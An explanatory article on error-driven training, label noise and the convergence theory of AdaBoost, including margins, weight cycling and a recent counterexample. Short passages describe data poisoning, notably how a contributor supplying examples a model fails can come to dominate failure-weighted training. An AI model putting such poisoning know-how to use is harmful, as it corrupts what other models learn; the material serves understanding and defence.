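# Adaptive training that reweights examples by a model's current errors, and how it can be gamed

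## How a model's errors become training weight

Error-driven training is a family of machine-learning methods that use a model's current errors to choose what it trains on next. Most models learn from examples, each an input (such as a photograph, an email or a maths problem) paired with an answer. The simplest training method goes through the examples in random order and weights them equally. Error-driven methods give more weight to examples the model currently gets wrong, or add new examples like them. AdaBoost, an algorithm from the 1990s, works this way, as do many of the rules used to pick problems for language models in reinforcement learning.

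The motive is mostly to save computation. Training on web-scale data can take months, and Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022) argue in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable* that most of the computation is wasted on examples the model has already learnt or cannot learn. Learnt examples are easy to skip because the model's errors on them are small. But its errors on unlearnable examples are large, so a rule that favours large errors will pick those first.

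### The loop

All the methods repeat the same loop. They score some examples with the current model, use the scores to set how much each example influences the next update, and update the model. Then they score again, because each update changes which examples the model fails.

The score is usually a loss, a number that measures how badly the model's output fits the recorded label (the answer stored with the example). For a model that outputs probabilities, the standard loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the recorded label. If a spam filter gives "spam" a probability of 0.9 on an email with the recorded label "spam", the loss is about 0.1. If it gives "spam" a probability of 0.01, the loss is about 4.6. Some outputs, such as computer programs, vary too much to compare with a single stored answer, so a checker scores them for correctness instead.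 The checker can be a program, an answer key or another model, and it often returns only pass or fail.

Trainers turn error scores into influence on training in four ways. They can multiply the loss on some examples. For instance, the developer of a spam filter might make every misfiled email count three times in the next round. They can sample high-error examples more often, as flashcard apps do with missed words. They can set a cut-off and drop the easy examples altogether. They can also make new examples of the kind the model gets wrong.

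The multiplier and the sampling probability are close to interchangeable, since an example that counts three times moves the model as much, on average, as one that comes up three times as often. In a common kind of cut-off, which Mindermann and colleagues describe, the trainer draws a large batch at random, ranks it by score and trains only on the top of the ranking. If the trainer adds new examples, the existing stock no longer limits how far one failure can spread. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) started from a single reading question that asked which of two events came second. Several language models named the first. The researchers generated more questions of the same form, and three models failed over 85% of them. They used the questions for testing, but a trainer could also use them to train the model.

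Even ordinary training gives more weight to examples the model gets wrong, and error-driven methods strengthen this tendency. *A Curriculum View of Robust Loss Functions* (2023) rewrites p, the probability that the model gives to the recorded label, as 1/(1 + e^(−Δ)), where Δ is the gap between the model's raw score for that label and the pooled raw scores of all the other labels. The derivative of the usual loss, −log p, with respect to Δ has size 1 − p, which acts as a weight on the example. The email at p = 0.9 gets a weight of 0.1, and the one at p = 0.01 gets 0.99, about ten times as much.

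### Four causes of a measured error

A measured error is a disagreement between the model's output and the recorded label. The loss is the same whether the output or the label is wrong. The disagreement can have four causes.

The model may not have learned the example yet. Vendrow and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model, how many six-seat buses are needed to carry 67 classes of 66 students each. The answer is exactly 737, but the model rounded it up to 738. More or better training could remove an error like that.

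The outcome may be random. If it rains on 70% of days like today, a forecaster who gives rain a probability of 0.7 can't improve the forecast, but still has an average loss of about 0.61. Ambiguous examples are much the same. For instance, Vendrow and colleagues discarded a visual question about whether a baby has socks on, which can't be answered from the photograph.

A model's answer may be counted as an error because the label is wrong. In SVAMP, a set of school arithmetic problems, one question begins with 14 bags of cookies and asks how many bags there are, but the recorded answer is 2. Wrong labels are called label noise, whether they arise by chance, by systematic mistake or on purpose. Checkers can also reject correct answers. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a programming task whose tests import a function named `get_annotation`.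 The task description never mentions that name, so a working solution that uses another name fails.

Someone who supplies training data may also cause errors deliberately, either by attaching a wrong label or by choosing a correctly labeled input because the model gets it wrong. Researchers call this poisoning when the aim is to change what the model learns.

Random outcomes and wrong labels leave irreducible loss, the part of the loss that a model cannot remove by learning the underlying pattern. A large model can still drive its loss on a wrong label to zero by memorising the label, so Mindermann and colleagues estimate irreducible loss with a second model that has never trained on that example. Without memorisation, the loss on a wrong label rises as the model gets better at the task. If the probability it gives to the false answer drops from 0.1 to 0.001, for example, the loss climbs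 from 2.3 to 6.9, and an error-driven method would train more on the example as a result.

*When does loss-based prioritization fail?* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2021) divides high-loss examples into two groups. Difficult or rare examples are more useful for training than the median example, while corrupted ones are less useful. How many of each a method selects depends partly on how good the model already is.

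### Enrichment

Suppose that 500 of 10,000 examples have wrong labels, and that a good model is marked wrong on all 500 because it gives the true answer. If it also fails 10% of the 9,500 correctly labeled examples, that adds 950 failures, and bad labels account for about 34% of the 1,450 total. If further training lowers the failure rate on correctly labeled examples to 1%, only 95 of those failures remain, and the same 500 bad labels account for about 84% of the total. The share of failures caused by bad labels rises because the model has improved, even though the number of bad labels hasn't changed.

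If a fraction n of the examples is mislabelled, and the model fails on a fraction m of those and a fraction e of the correctly labelled ones, then mislabelled examples make up nm / (nm + (1 − n)e) of its failures. The calculation above sets m to 1, which assumes that the model never memorises or otherwise reproduces a wrong label. The table relaxes that assumption and keeps n at 5%.

| Failure rate on sound examples | Bad labels among failures, if the model fails all of them | If it fails half of them | If it fails a tenth of them |
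|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 21% | 12% | 3% |
| 10% | 34% | 21% | 5% |
| 5% | 51% | 34% | 10% |
| 1% | 84% | 72% | 34% |

If the model fails equally often on mislabeled and sound examples, mislabeled examples make up 5% of its failures, the same share as in the data. Enrichment occurs only when the model fails more often on mislabeled examples than on sound ones. If it fails less often on them, their share of the failures drops below 5%, as in the top right corner of the table.

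Five per cent is a realistic rate of wrong labels. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) estimated an average of at least 3.3% across ten widely used test sets, ranging from 0.15% for MNIST's handwritten digits to about 10% for QuickDraw's sketches. For ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, they found about 6%. That estimate rose to nearly 20%, which includes pictures with more than one valid label, after experts also reviewed images their software had not flagged.

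In a sample of 300 questions from SVAMP, a set of school maths problems, Vendrow and colleagues found 30 with flaws. Language models made 18.8 errors on average before the sample was cleaned and 4.3 afterwards, so the flaws accounted for 77% of the failures. These figures imply that the models failed under 2% of the sound questions and about half of the flawed ones. If they had failed every flawed question, flaws would have accounted for nearly 90% of the failures. In GSM8K, another set of school maths problems, 27 of 300 questions had flaws, but the models failed fewer than one in five of those, and the flaws explained only 48% of the failures. A model can pass a flawed question if the intended answer is still obvious, or if it has already seen the question with its wrong answer. The reviewers inspected only questions that at least one model had failed, so there may be more flawed ones that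 every model passed.

OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, by having at least six software engineers review each of the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 runs. The engineers found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of these tasks. That is about 82 tasks, or at least 16% of the whole set. Experts had already screened the set for such faults in 2024, so careful curation does not prevent the remaining faults from concentrating among the tasks a model fails.

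A checker can also err in the model's favour. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that OpenAI later judged roughly 30% of the tasks in a successor benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, to be broken, and that the best models passed 80.3% of the tasks. If both figures are right, those models must have passed many broken tasks. Some broken tasks have tests that cover too little of the requested feature, so incomplete work passes. An error-driven method would treat such a task as learnt and drop it.

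All of these are test sets. For training data, *Prioritized training on points that are learnable* (2021), a workshop version of the work by Mindermann and colleagues, added 10% random label noise to three image collections and found that the points with the highest loss were overwhelmingly mislabelled.

Many of a strong model's apparent failures are real mistakes. Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022), in *When does dough become a bagel?*, had a panel of five review all 676 apparent mistakes of a strong image classifier on part of ImageNet. In 298 cases (44%), the model was right, the case was unclear or the original label was wrong. The other 378 were real mistakes, and about 41% of those were plain to anyone who understood the classes, such as calling a picture of dough a jigsaw puzzle. Vendrow and colleagues found flaws in only 2 of the 270 high-school maths questions they checked, and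 those flaws explained just 5% of the failures.

Practitioners who expect a lot of noise reverse the rule and give high-loss examples less weight. Robust loss functions typically do this, as *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning* (2018) notes, and *Hard Samples, Bad Labels* (2025) tests two that cut the weight of examples likely to carry a wrong label. Whether raising or lowering the weight helps depends on what caused the errors, which can't be determined from the loss alone.

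### When the model learns the wrong labels

The assumption that a model's predictions disagree with every wrong label holds best in the middle of training. In *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, after flipping 40% of the labels at random. At first the network learned to predict the true class, even for many of the pictures with a wrong label. Later it memorised the wrong labels. They also proved that a linear classifier goes through the same two phases. While it learns the real pattern, the correctly labelled examples have less and less influence on the updates and the wrongly labelled ones have more, even though there is no reweighting rule. This enrichment continues until the wrong labels dominate the updates and the classifier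 fits them all.

Once the model has memorised a wrong label, it no longer fails on that example. The share of failures with wrong labels falls, which looks like progress even though nobody has corrected a label. Models may memorise human mistakes sooner than artificial ones. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) compared human annotation errors with synthetic errors at the same rate and found that networks memorised the human ones more easily. The paper's explanation is that people mislabel misleading or ambiguous pictures, where the errors follow a pattern.

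A model can agree with wrong labels it has never trained on. Northcutt and colleagues ranked 34 image classifiers on the mislabelled part of ImageNet's validation set. NASNet, a large model, came first when they scored it against the original, wrong labels and 29th against the corrected ones. ResNet-18, a much smaller model, went from last to first. Larger models may plausibly learn the annotators' habits as well as what the images show, though Northcutt and colleagues leave this open. If so, enrichment is stronger for haphazard label errors than for systematic ones, which a capable model may reproduce.

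### Three settings

How much this matters depends on where the labels come from. If they are truthfully recorded and never change, a measured error means either that the model has more to learn or that the outcome was random. The case for error-driven training is strongest under these conditions.

Accidental labeling errors may be random or systematic (annotators often confuse tigers with cheetahs, for example), but nobody tailors them to the training method, so the error rate is a stable property of the data. A trainer can audit a sample, put the measured error rate into the formula and estimate roughly how much of the extra weight goes to bad labels.

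That estimate is unreliable when the labels or feedback come from a party with something to gain, because that party can respond to the weighting rule. Suppose a contributor supplies 100 of 10,000 examples and arranges for the model to fail all of them, which is possible even with correct labels. Early on, while the model fails half of the other examples, those 100 make up 2% of its failures. Once it fails only 1% of the others, they make up just over half. If the trainer keeps only failures, a contributor with 1% of the data then controls about half of what the model trains on.

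## AdaBoost and what is proved about its convergence

AdaBoost has the most complete theory of any error-driven method. Its theorems are stated in terms of the recorded labels, so they hold whether or not those labels are true.

Boosting began as a question in learning theory: can repeated use of a learning procedure that does only slightly better than guessing produce a classifier that is almost always right? Robert Schapire showed in 1990 that it can, and *Overview of AdaBoost* (Beja-Battais, 2023) dates modern boosting from that year. *A Decision-Theoretic Generalization of On-Line Learning and an Application to Boosting* (Freund and Schapire, 1997) then presented AdaBoost, an algorithm simple enough for everyday use. The name is short for "adaptive boosting", because the algorithm adjusts to the error rates it meets and doesn't need to know them in advance.

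Whether AdaBoost converges depends on which quantity is meant. The proofs are strong for the training error and for the exponential loss, which AdaBoost turns out to minimise, and weaker for the margins of the final vote. The example weights appear not to converge.

### The algorithm

There are m examples, each with an input x and a label y that is either +1 or −1. A weak learner receives the examples with weights that add up to 1 and returns a classifier h, which outputs +1 or −1 for any input. The classifier's weighted error ε is the total weight of the examples it misclassifies. Guessing by coin toss has an average weighted error of ½, and the classifier's edge, γ = ½ − ε, measures how much better it does than that. To count as a weak learner, a procedure must return a classifier with a positive edge whatever the weights are. In practice the procedure is often simple, such as a search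 for the best rule that tests one feature (for example, whether an email contains the word "prize"). Several of the papers below define the edge as 1 − 2ε, which is twice as large, but the figures here use ½ − ε.

AdaBoost runs as follows.

1. Give every example the weight 1/m.
2. Pass the weighted examples to the weak learner, and compute the weighted error ε of the classifier it returns.
3. Give that classifier the vote weight α = ½ ln((1 − ε)/ε).
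4. Multiply the weight of each failed example by e^α and of each correct one by e^(−α). Then divide all the weights by their sum, Z, so that they add up to 1 again.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for T rounds. The final classifier adds up the weighted votes, F(x) = α₁h₁(x) + … + α_T h_T(x), and outputs the sign of F(x).

Suppose ten examples have a weight of 0.10 each, and the first classifier misclassifies three of them. Its weighted error is 0.3, so its vote weight is ½ ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.42. Step 4 raises the weight of each misclassified example to 0.153 and lowers that of each correct one to 0.065. Dividing by the sum of all ten weights, 0.917, gives 0.167 and 0.071, so the three misclassified examples now hold exactly half the total weight.

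In every round, AdaBoost reweights the examples so that those the chosen classifier got wrong hold half the total weight. Belanich and Ortiz (2015), in *On the Convergence Properties of Optimal AdaBoost*, write the update as a division. If the misclassified examples held a share ε of the weight before the update, each of their weights is divided by 2ε, and the weight of each correctly classified example is divided by 2(1 − ε). On the new weights that classifier is no better than chance, so the weak learner has to find a different one. The weight of a misclassified example grows most when ε is small. If a classifier gets just one of 1,000 equally weighted examples wrong, that example goes from 0.1% of the weight to 50%.

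Suppose the run on ten examples continues with a classifier that fails three of the other examples, and then one that fails the remaining four. Their weighted errors are 0.214 and 0.182, and their vote weights 0.65 and 0.75. The weight of each example changes like this:

| Examples | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three that classifier 1 fails | 0.100 | 0.167 | 0.106 | 0.065 | 0.54 |
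| Three that classifier 2 fails | 0.100 | 0.071 | 0.167 | 0.102 | 0.29 |
| Four that classifier 3 fails | 0.100 | 0.071 | 0.045 | 0.125 | 0.18 |

On their own, the classifiers get 70%, 70% and 60% of the examples right. But each example has only one vote against it, and no single vote outweighs the other two combined, so the combined classifier is right on all ten. The last column shows the margin, which is the vote weight for the recorded label minus the vote weight against it, divided by the total. It runs from −1 to 1 and is positive when the combined classifier is right.

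### Why the training error reaches zero

If every round has an edge of at least γ, the training error after T rounds is at most e^(−2γ²T). Hsu sets out the proof in four steps in the lecture notes *AdaBoost*.

The first step of the proof is to bound the fraction of errors by the exponential loss, which is easier to track. The exponential loss is the average of e^(−yF(x)) over the examples. When the vote is wrong on an example, yF(x) is zero or negative, so e^(−yF(x)) is at least 1. When the vote is right, e^(−yF(x)) is still positive. The fraction of errors is therefore no larger than the exponential loss.

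The second step is to unroll the weight updates. Each round multiplies an example's weight by e^(−αyh(x)) and divides it by Z. After T rounds, the weight is e^(−yF(x)) divided by m·Z₁·Z₂·…·Z_T. The weights add up to 1, so the exponential loss equals Z₁·Z₂·…·Z_T.

The third part of the proof computes Z for one round. The correctly classified examples held a share 1 − ε of the weight and the misclassified ones held a share ε, so Z = (1 − ε)e^(−α) + εe^α. The vote weight in step 3 of the algorithm is the value of α that minimizes Z. Substituting it gives Z = 2√(ε(1 − ε)), which equals √(1 − 4γ²).

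Fourth, since 1 + x never exceeds e^x, √(1 − 4γ²) is at most e^(−2γ²). Multiplying T such factors gives the bound.

In the run on ten examples, Z is 0.917, 0.821 and 0.771, and the product is 0.58. The bound therefore allows an error rate of up to 58% after three rounds, although the actual rate is already zero. But the bound shrinks exponentially. An error rate on 1,000 examples can only be a multiple of 1/1,000, so once the bound drops below that, there are no errors left. With an edge of 0.1, e^(−0.02T) drops below 0.001 at round 346. A million examples would need only 691 rounds, since the number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the number of examples. With an edge of 0.01, 1,000 examples would need 34,539 rounds.

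These results depend on the weak-learning assumption, which requires an edge on every weighting that AdaBoost produces, including the lopsided ones late in a run. A single mislabelled duplicate can break this assumption. It creates two examples with the same input and opposite labels, so every classifier gets exactly one of them right. Once each holds half the weight, no classifier has an edge.

### The exponential loss without a guaranteed edge

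When the assumption fails, the training error may never reach zero, but AdaBoost still reduces the exponential loss. An example's weight is its share of that loss. Each round, AdaBoost picks the classifier whose vote would reduce the loss fastest, then sets the vote weight that reduces it most. This is coordinate descent, which changes one coordinate (here, one classifier's total vote) at a time.

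Schapire, in *The Convergence Rate of AdaBoost*, gives a case with three examples and two classifiers where no finite votes minimize the loss. The classifiers have total votes a and b. Each gets a different one of the first two examples wrong, and both get the third right, so the loss is ⅓(e^(b−a) + e^(a−b) + e^(−a−b)). The sum of the first two terms is smallest when a = b, and the third term keeps shrinking as both votes grow, so the loss approaches ⅔ but never reaches it.

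Researchers already knew that AdaBoost's loss always approaches its minimum, but the only fully general bound on the remaining gap shrank like 1/√(log t) after t rounds. Ignoring constants, that bound reaches 0.1 only after e^100 rounds. Schapire conjectured a polynomial bound and offered $100 for a proof or a refutation.

*The Rate of Convergence of AdaBoost* (Mukherjee, Rudin and Schapire, 2011) proves that, for any set of votes whose sizes add up to B, AdaBoost reaches a loss at most δ above the loss of those votes within 13B⁶/δ⁵ rounds. For B = 10 and δ = 0.1, that is 1.3 trillion rounds, so the bound is too large to help plan a run, but it rules out the vastly slower convergence that the earlier bound allowed.

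The proof tracks how far AdaBoost's loss is above the target and how far its votes are from the nearest votes that would meet the target. If this distance between votes is small, some classifier must have a large edge, and the loss drops quickly. If the distance is growing, AdaBoost must be taking large steps, which it does only when the edge is large, so the loss also drops.

Mukherjee and colleagues prove in a second theorem that AdaBoost comes within δ of the lowest possible loss in C/δ rounds. The dependence on δ cannot be improved in general. The constant C depends on the data set and can exceed 2^m in the worst cases. The proof divides the examples into those whose loss can shrink to zero and those that stay near the decision boundary forever. In Schapire's tiny case, the third example's loss can shrink to zero, while the first two examples stay near the boundary.

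*A Primal-Dual Convergence Analysis of Boosting* (2011), which reached a similar division in parallel, compares this rate with the one under weak learning, where the number of rounds grows only with ln(1/δ). Reducing δ from 1/100 to 1/10,000 doubles ln(1/δ) but multiplies 1/δ by a hundred. Mukherjee and colleagues acknowledge that a lower loss doesn't always mean better accuracy on new data.

### Boosting as a game

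Much of what AdaBoost does is easier to understand as a game between two players. The first picks an example and the second picks a classifier. The second player wins a point if the classifier is right on the example and loses a point if it is wrong. Both players can choose at random, in which case the first player's probabilities are weights on the examples and the second player's are the classifiers' weights in a vote.

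Rudin, Daubechies and Schapire (2004), in *The Dynamics of AdaBoost*, apply John von Neumann's minimax theorem, which implies that neither player in a zero-sum game gains by hearing the other's strategy first. If γ* is the best edge any classifier has on the hardest possible weighting of the examples, the theorem guarantees a weighted vote that gives every example a margin of at least 2γ*, and no vote can guarantee more. So some weighted vote classifies every example correctly if and only if some classifier has a positive edge on each weighting.

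If a vote gives every example a margin of at least 0.2, then its average margin under any weighting of the examples is also at least 0.2. That average is a mixture of the single classifiers' scores, each of which is twice that classifier's edge, so at least one classifier must have an edge of 0.1 or more. Only the converse, which is harder, needs von Neumann's theorem. It states that if some classifier has an edge of at least 0.1 for each possible weighting, then some vote gives every example a margin of at least 0.2.

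For the three classifiers in the table, the hardest weighting gives each row a third of the total weight. Every classifier then has an error of 1/3 and an edge of 1/6. The best vote counts the three equally and gives every example a margin of 1/3. After three rounds, AdaBoost's smallest margin was only 0.18.

AdaBoost's weight update is a strategy for the player who picks examples. Freund and Schapire's paper starts with a different problem, in which someone, such as an investor choosing among funds, has to divide resources among several options each round without knowing how any of them will perform. The paper adapts a rule from Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth that multiplies each option's share after every round by a factor that depends on how well the option just did. In boosting, the options are the examples, and an example does well for the player when the classifier misclassifies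 it. Trainers can apply the same update to whole groups of examples.

This strategy gives another way to prove the training-error result. Suppose the trainer uses the same α in every round and counts all classifiers equally. Unrolling the weights as before and applying a standard bound on Z shows that every example has a margin of at least 2γ − α/2 − (ln m)/(αT). The best choice of α makes this bound 2γ − √(2 ln m / T). For an edge of 0.1 and 1,000 examples, the guaranteed margin becomes positive at 346 rounds, the same number as before. With about 34,500 rounds and a correspondingly smaller α, it reaches 0.18, close to the 0.2 given by the minimax theorem.

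But the trainer has to fix the number of rounds beforehand to choose that α. AdaBoost avoids this by recomputing α from each round's error, and it makes faster progress when the edge is large. However, its margins need not approach the maximum.

### Why test error can keep falling

Margins help explain an observation that puzzled researchers in the 1990s. In *Boosting the Margin*, Schapire, Freund and colleagues (1998) boosted decision trees on a letter-recognition data set. A single tree had a test error of 13.8%. After five rounds of boosting, the training error was zero and the test error was 8.4%. Further boosting still reduced the test error, to 3.1% by round 1,000. The combined classifier had over two million tree nodes by then, and under the usual theory, a model so much more complex than the five-tree version should do worse on new data.

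An example's weight is proportional to e^(−yF(x)), which shrinks as the vote gets the example right more decisively. Examples with small margins therefore keep the largest weights even when there are no errors. In the table above, the four examples with a margin of 0.18 have the highest weight after round 3, although the vote is right on them. In the letter experiment, the share of training examples with a margin below 0.5 fell from 7.7% at round 5 to zero by round 100.

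Schapire and colleagues used margins to bound test error. Their bound holds with high probability when training and test examples are drawn independently from the same source. For any threshold θ, the test error is at most the fraction of training examples with a margin of θ or less, plus a term of order √(log m · log N / (mθ²)), where m is the number of training examples and N is the number of classifiers the weak learner can choose from. The number of rounds doesn't appear in the bound, so combining 1,000 trees instead of five doesn't in itself increase it.

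The proof uses the same idea as opinion polling, where a landslide can be called from a smaller sample than a close election. If most margins are large, a random sample of the voting classifiers nearly always gives the same answer as the full vote. By the inequality in the proof, keeping the chance of a misleading sample under 1% takes about 150 sampled classifiers when θ is 0.5 and nearly 15,000 when θ is 0.05. A vote with large margins can therefore be approximated by a vote of far fewer classifiers, and there are few enough of these smaller votes for ordinary statistics to bound their test error.

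The bound is too loose to give useful numerical predictions, as the paper states. With 10,000 examples, 1,000 possible classifiers and θ = 0.2, its second term is about 0.4 before including any hidden constant.

The statistician Leo Breiman raised a stronger objection. He designed an algorithm, arc-gv, that reached larger margins than AdaBoost but did worse on test data in almost every case. *How Boosting the Margin Can Also Boost Classifier Complexity* replies that the bound depends on the complexity of the base classifiers as well as on the margins, so larger margins don't help if the algorithm obtains them with more complex trees. This explanation reconciles Breiman's results with the theorem, but it also means that nobody can rank two boosting algorithms by their margins alone.

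The test error does not always keep falling, either. When Belanich and Ortiz ran AdaBoost on a heart-disease data set for 20,000 rounds, the test error appeared to rise during the first 5,000 and then level off. They consider this levelling-off more dependable than AdaBoost's resistance to overfitting.

### The maximum margin

AdaBoost's success may come partly from large margins, which raises the question of whether it finds the largest ones. Minimizing the exponential loss doesn't guarantee that it does. If a weighted vote gets every example right, however narrowly, multiplying all its weights by the same growing number drives the loss to zero but leaves the margins unchanged. Whatever margins AdaBoost achieves must therefore come from the order and size of its steps.

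The training-error proof extends to margins with little change. Hsu shows that if every edge is at least γ, the fraction of examples with a margin of θ or less shrinks exponentially for any θ below γ. With an edge of 0.1 and 1,000 examples, every margin is above 0.05 after 673 rounds. However, the proof only guarantees margins up to around 0.1, about half of the 0.2 that the best vote is certain to reach or exceed.

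In experiments, AdaBoost often seemed to reach the maximum margin, but for some years nobody knew whether it always did. In 2004, Rudin, Schapire and Daubechies showed that it does not. In their example, with eight examples and eight classifiers, AdaBoost stays below the maximum margin forever, even though the weak learner always returns the best classifier available. They also found a smaller case, with four examples and five classifiers, where AdaBoost reaches the maximum if the weak learner picks optimal classifiers but can fall short if it picks good but not optimal ones. Their later paper, *Precise Statements of Convergence for AdaBoost and arc-gv*, shows that when the edges stay within a small interval, the limiting margin does as well.

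Falling short of the maximum margin may not matter much in practice. Rudin and colleagues cite tightly controlled tests in which algorithms built to maximise the margin tended to do worse than AdaBoost.

### Weights that never settle

The 2004 results came from following the example weights from round to round. The weights converge to fixed values if no vote can get every example right. They never converge if some vote can, because each round then raises the total weight of the examples misclassified in that round from ε, which is at most ½ − γ, to exactly ½. At least γ of the weight therefore moves in every round.

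Even when AdaBoost's weights can't converge, they may cycle. In the ten-example run, the three rows of the table hold 0.194, 0.306 and 0.5 of the total weight after round 3. If the weak learner can only return those three classifiers and always picks the one with the lowest weighted error, it picks classifier 1 next, then 2, then 3, and keeps repeating that order. The totals approach 0.191, 0.309 and 0.5, and these values rotate among the rows. Rudin and colleagues proved this for three examples and three classifiers that each misclassify a different example. The ten examples reduce to that case because AdaBoost treats identically classified examples as one. Each classifier returns every third round with the same vote weight, so the final classifier approaches an equal vote of the three even though the example weights keep changing, and the smallest margin approaches its maximum of 1/3.

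Rudin and colleagues found cycles almost every time they ran AdaBoost on small random problems, and also on some with hundreds of dimensions. They proved that if AdaBoost cycles, it cycles only among examples that share the smallest margin, and they could compute the margin directly from the cycle. Rudin, Schapire and Daubechies (2012) asked in *Open Problem* whether AdaBoost always cycles. If it does, questions about its long-run behaviour could be answered by studying the cycle.

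Belanich and Ortiz reported runs on real data sets that did not appear to cycle. Beja-Battais nevertheless wrote in 2023 that a newer version of their work had proved, as an intermediate result, the conjecture that AdaBoost's weights always converge to a cycle. Wang (2026), in *Resolving AdaBoost Cycling with LLMs*, contradicts that claim with a counterexample in which 2,500 examples start with equal weights, there are eight classifiers, and the weights never converge to a cycle. In every round some classifier has an edge of at least 0.1 (Wang's "weak-learning margin 1/5"), so the training error still reaches zero within 392 rounds.

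### How the counterexample works

The construction joins a small problem A, which has four examples and four classifiers, with a small problem B, which has five examples and four classifiers. Wang pairs every A example with every B example, which makes 20 combined examples. Four of the eight classifiers use only the A half of a pair, and the other four use only the B half. If each pair's initial weight is an A weight times a B weight, a round that picks an A classifier changes only the A weights. In effect, two AdaBoost runs share one sequence of rounds, and each round updates whichever run has the larger edge.

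In the long run, AdaBoost works in bursts of five rounds, each burst on a single problem. Each problem alternates between two states, switching with each burst it gets. A burst also brings the problem closer to exact alternation, by a factor that differs between A and B. The problem further from exact alternation has the larger edge, so it gets the next burst.

A simpler process shows why this can't repeat. It starts with two positive numbers, x and y, and repeatedly cuts whichever is larger, x to half its value or y to two-thirds. For the pattern of cuts to repeat, the cuts in each cycle would have to shrink x and y by the same factor. That would require a power of 2 to equal a power of 3, which is impossible. The share of cuts that go to x tends to an irrational number, about 0.369, whereas in a repeating pattern it would be a ratio of whole numbers.

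In Wang's construction, the share of bursts that go to A tends to a limit of about 0.4026, and this limit is also irrational. Each A burst switches A's state, which can be read from the weights. If the weights converged to a cycle, the order of the bursts would eventually repeat, and A's share would tend to a rational number.

AdaBoost normally starts from equal weights, so Wang copies each of the 20 combined examples in proportion to the starting weight the argument needs, which gives 2,500 examples. A computer then follows the first 140 rounds with guaranteed error bounds, until the weights are close enough to the alternating states for the general argument to apply. Sixteen finite claims depend on computation, and Wang checks them with exact rational arithmetic in the algebra program SymPy. A second implementation, in SageMath, repeats the main inequalities. The two implementations share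 a specification and some code, so a mistake in the specification would affect both.

The third version of the paper, dated November 2026, was still a preprint with no journal or conference attached. Language models did most of the technical work. GPT-5.4 Pro produced the key arguments over about 64 hours of computation, and Claude Opus 4.6 criticised the drafts. Wang reports that the models' critiques missed some errors and that human review took longer than producing the solution. The feedback from Schapire and Mukherjee is encouraging because Schapire helped pose the problem, but it isn't independent refereeing. Others can at least rerun the finite part of the proof using the published checks.

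The averages of the weights may converge even if the weights never cycle. In the counterexample, each problem keeps alternating between its two states, and the share of bursts that each problem receives converges. Every classifier's share of the total vote and the margins should therefore converge too. For measuring how hard an example is, its average AdaBoost weight over many rounds is better than its weight in the last round.

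Belanich and Ortiz proved a more general result that doesn't assume cycling. If ties for the best classifier eventually stop, the long-run average of almost any function of the weights converges, and so do the margins and the final classifier's test error. Every real data set they tried met this condition. No one has proved that it always holds, and *Some Open Problems in Optimal AdaBoost and Decision Stumps* (2015) states it as a conjecture.

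## Boosting when some labels are wrong

If some of the recorded labels are wrong, a training error of zero means that AdaBoost's final classifier has reproduced every mistake. The classifier should then be judged by how often it predicts the true label, which depends on how the mistakes arose. The mildest assumption is random classification noise, where each label is flipped with the same probability η, below ½. The harshest is malicious noise, where an adversary supplies a share of the examples and can choose both their inputs and their labels.

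### How one wrong label gathers weight

Suppose that one of 1,000 examples has a wrong label, and that every classifier the weak learner returns gives the true answer on it. AdaBoost counts each of those answers as an error. If the weighted error is 0.4 in every round, AdaBoost multiplies the example's weight by 1.25 each time. After 20 rounds, the weight has grown from 0.1% of the total to about 8.7%. A correctly labelled example that half of the classifiers get wrong ends up with only about 0.15%, because its losses in some rounds nearly cancel its gains in the others.

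The weights of ten mislabeled examples can't all grow like this for 20 rounds, since together they would reach 87% of the total. After 17 rounds they hold 44%. From then on, a classifier that gives the true answer on all ten has a weighted error of at least 0.44, even if it is right about everything else. The weak learner can often get a lower error by reproducing some of the wrong labels.

### An early experiment

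In *An Experimental Comparison of Three Methods for Constructing Ensembles of Decision Trees*, Dietterich (1999) measured how much wrong labels harm boosting. He used C4.5, a standard program for learning decision trees, on its own and in several ensembles, including AdaBoost with up to 100 trees and bagging with 200. Bagging trains each tree on a random resample of the data and combines the trees' predictions by vote. It is a useful comparison because it combines many trees without using their errors.

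On 33 data sets with no added noise, boosting was significantly more accurate than bagging on eight and less accurate on one. Dietterich then changed 5%, 10% or 20% of the labels in nine of the data sets to a randomly chosen wrong class. The table gives wins, losses and ties for the method named first in each column.

| Labels changed | Boosting against a single tree | Boosting against bagging | Bagging against a single tree |
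|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6–0–3 | 5–0–4 | 4–0–5 |
| 5% | 3–3–3 | 1–5–3 | 6–0–3 |
| 10% | 2–3–4 | 1–6–2 | 5–0–4 |
| 20% | 3–6–0 | 0–6–3 | 7–0–2 |

Changing 5% of the labels was enough to reverse the ranking of boosting and bagging. With 20% changed, boosting did worse than a single tree on six of the nine data sets. These counts are rough, because the significance test Dietterich used on most of the data sets is known to give too many false positives. He also chose these nine because the ensemble methods had already differed on them. He changed the labels before splitting the data, so the test labels were noisy too, although every method was tested on the same ones.

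### Long and Servedio's theorem

Researchers usually explained results like these by saying that AdaBoost's exponential weights give too much emphasis to noisy examples, so others designed boosters with gentler weights. Long and Servedio (2008), in *Random Classification Noise Defeats All Convex Potential Boosters*, proved that gentler weights can't solve the problem for a large family of boosters.

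A booster in this family minimises the average of a function φ(z) over the examples, where z = yF(x) is the score that the vote gives to the recorded label. The function must be what Long and Servedio call a convex potential, meaning that it is convex, has a continuous slope, never increases, is falling at z = 0 and approaches zero as z grows. AdaBoost uses e^(−z). Its variant LogitBoost uses ln(1 + e^(−z)), and another variant, MadaBoost, uses e^(−z) for positive z and 1 − z otherwise.

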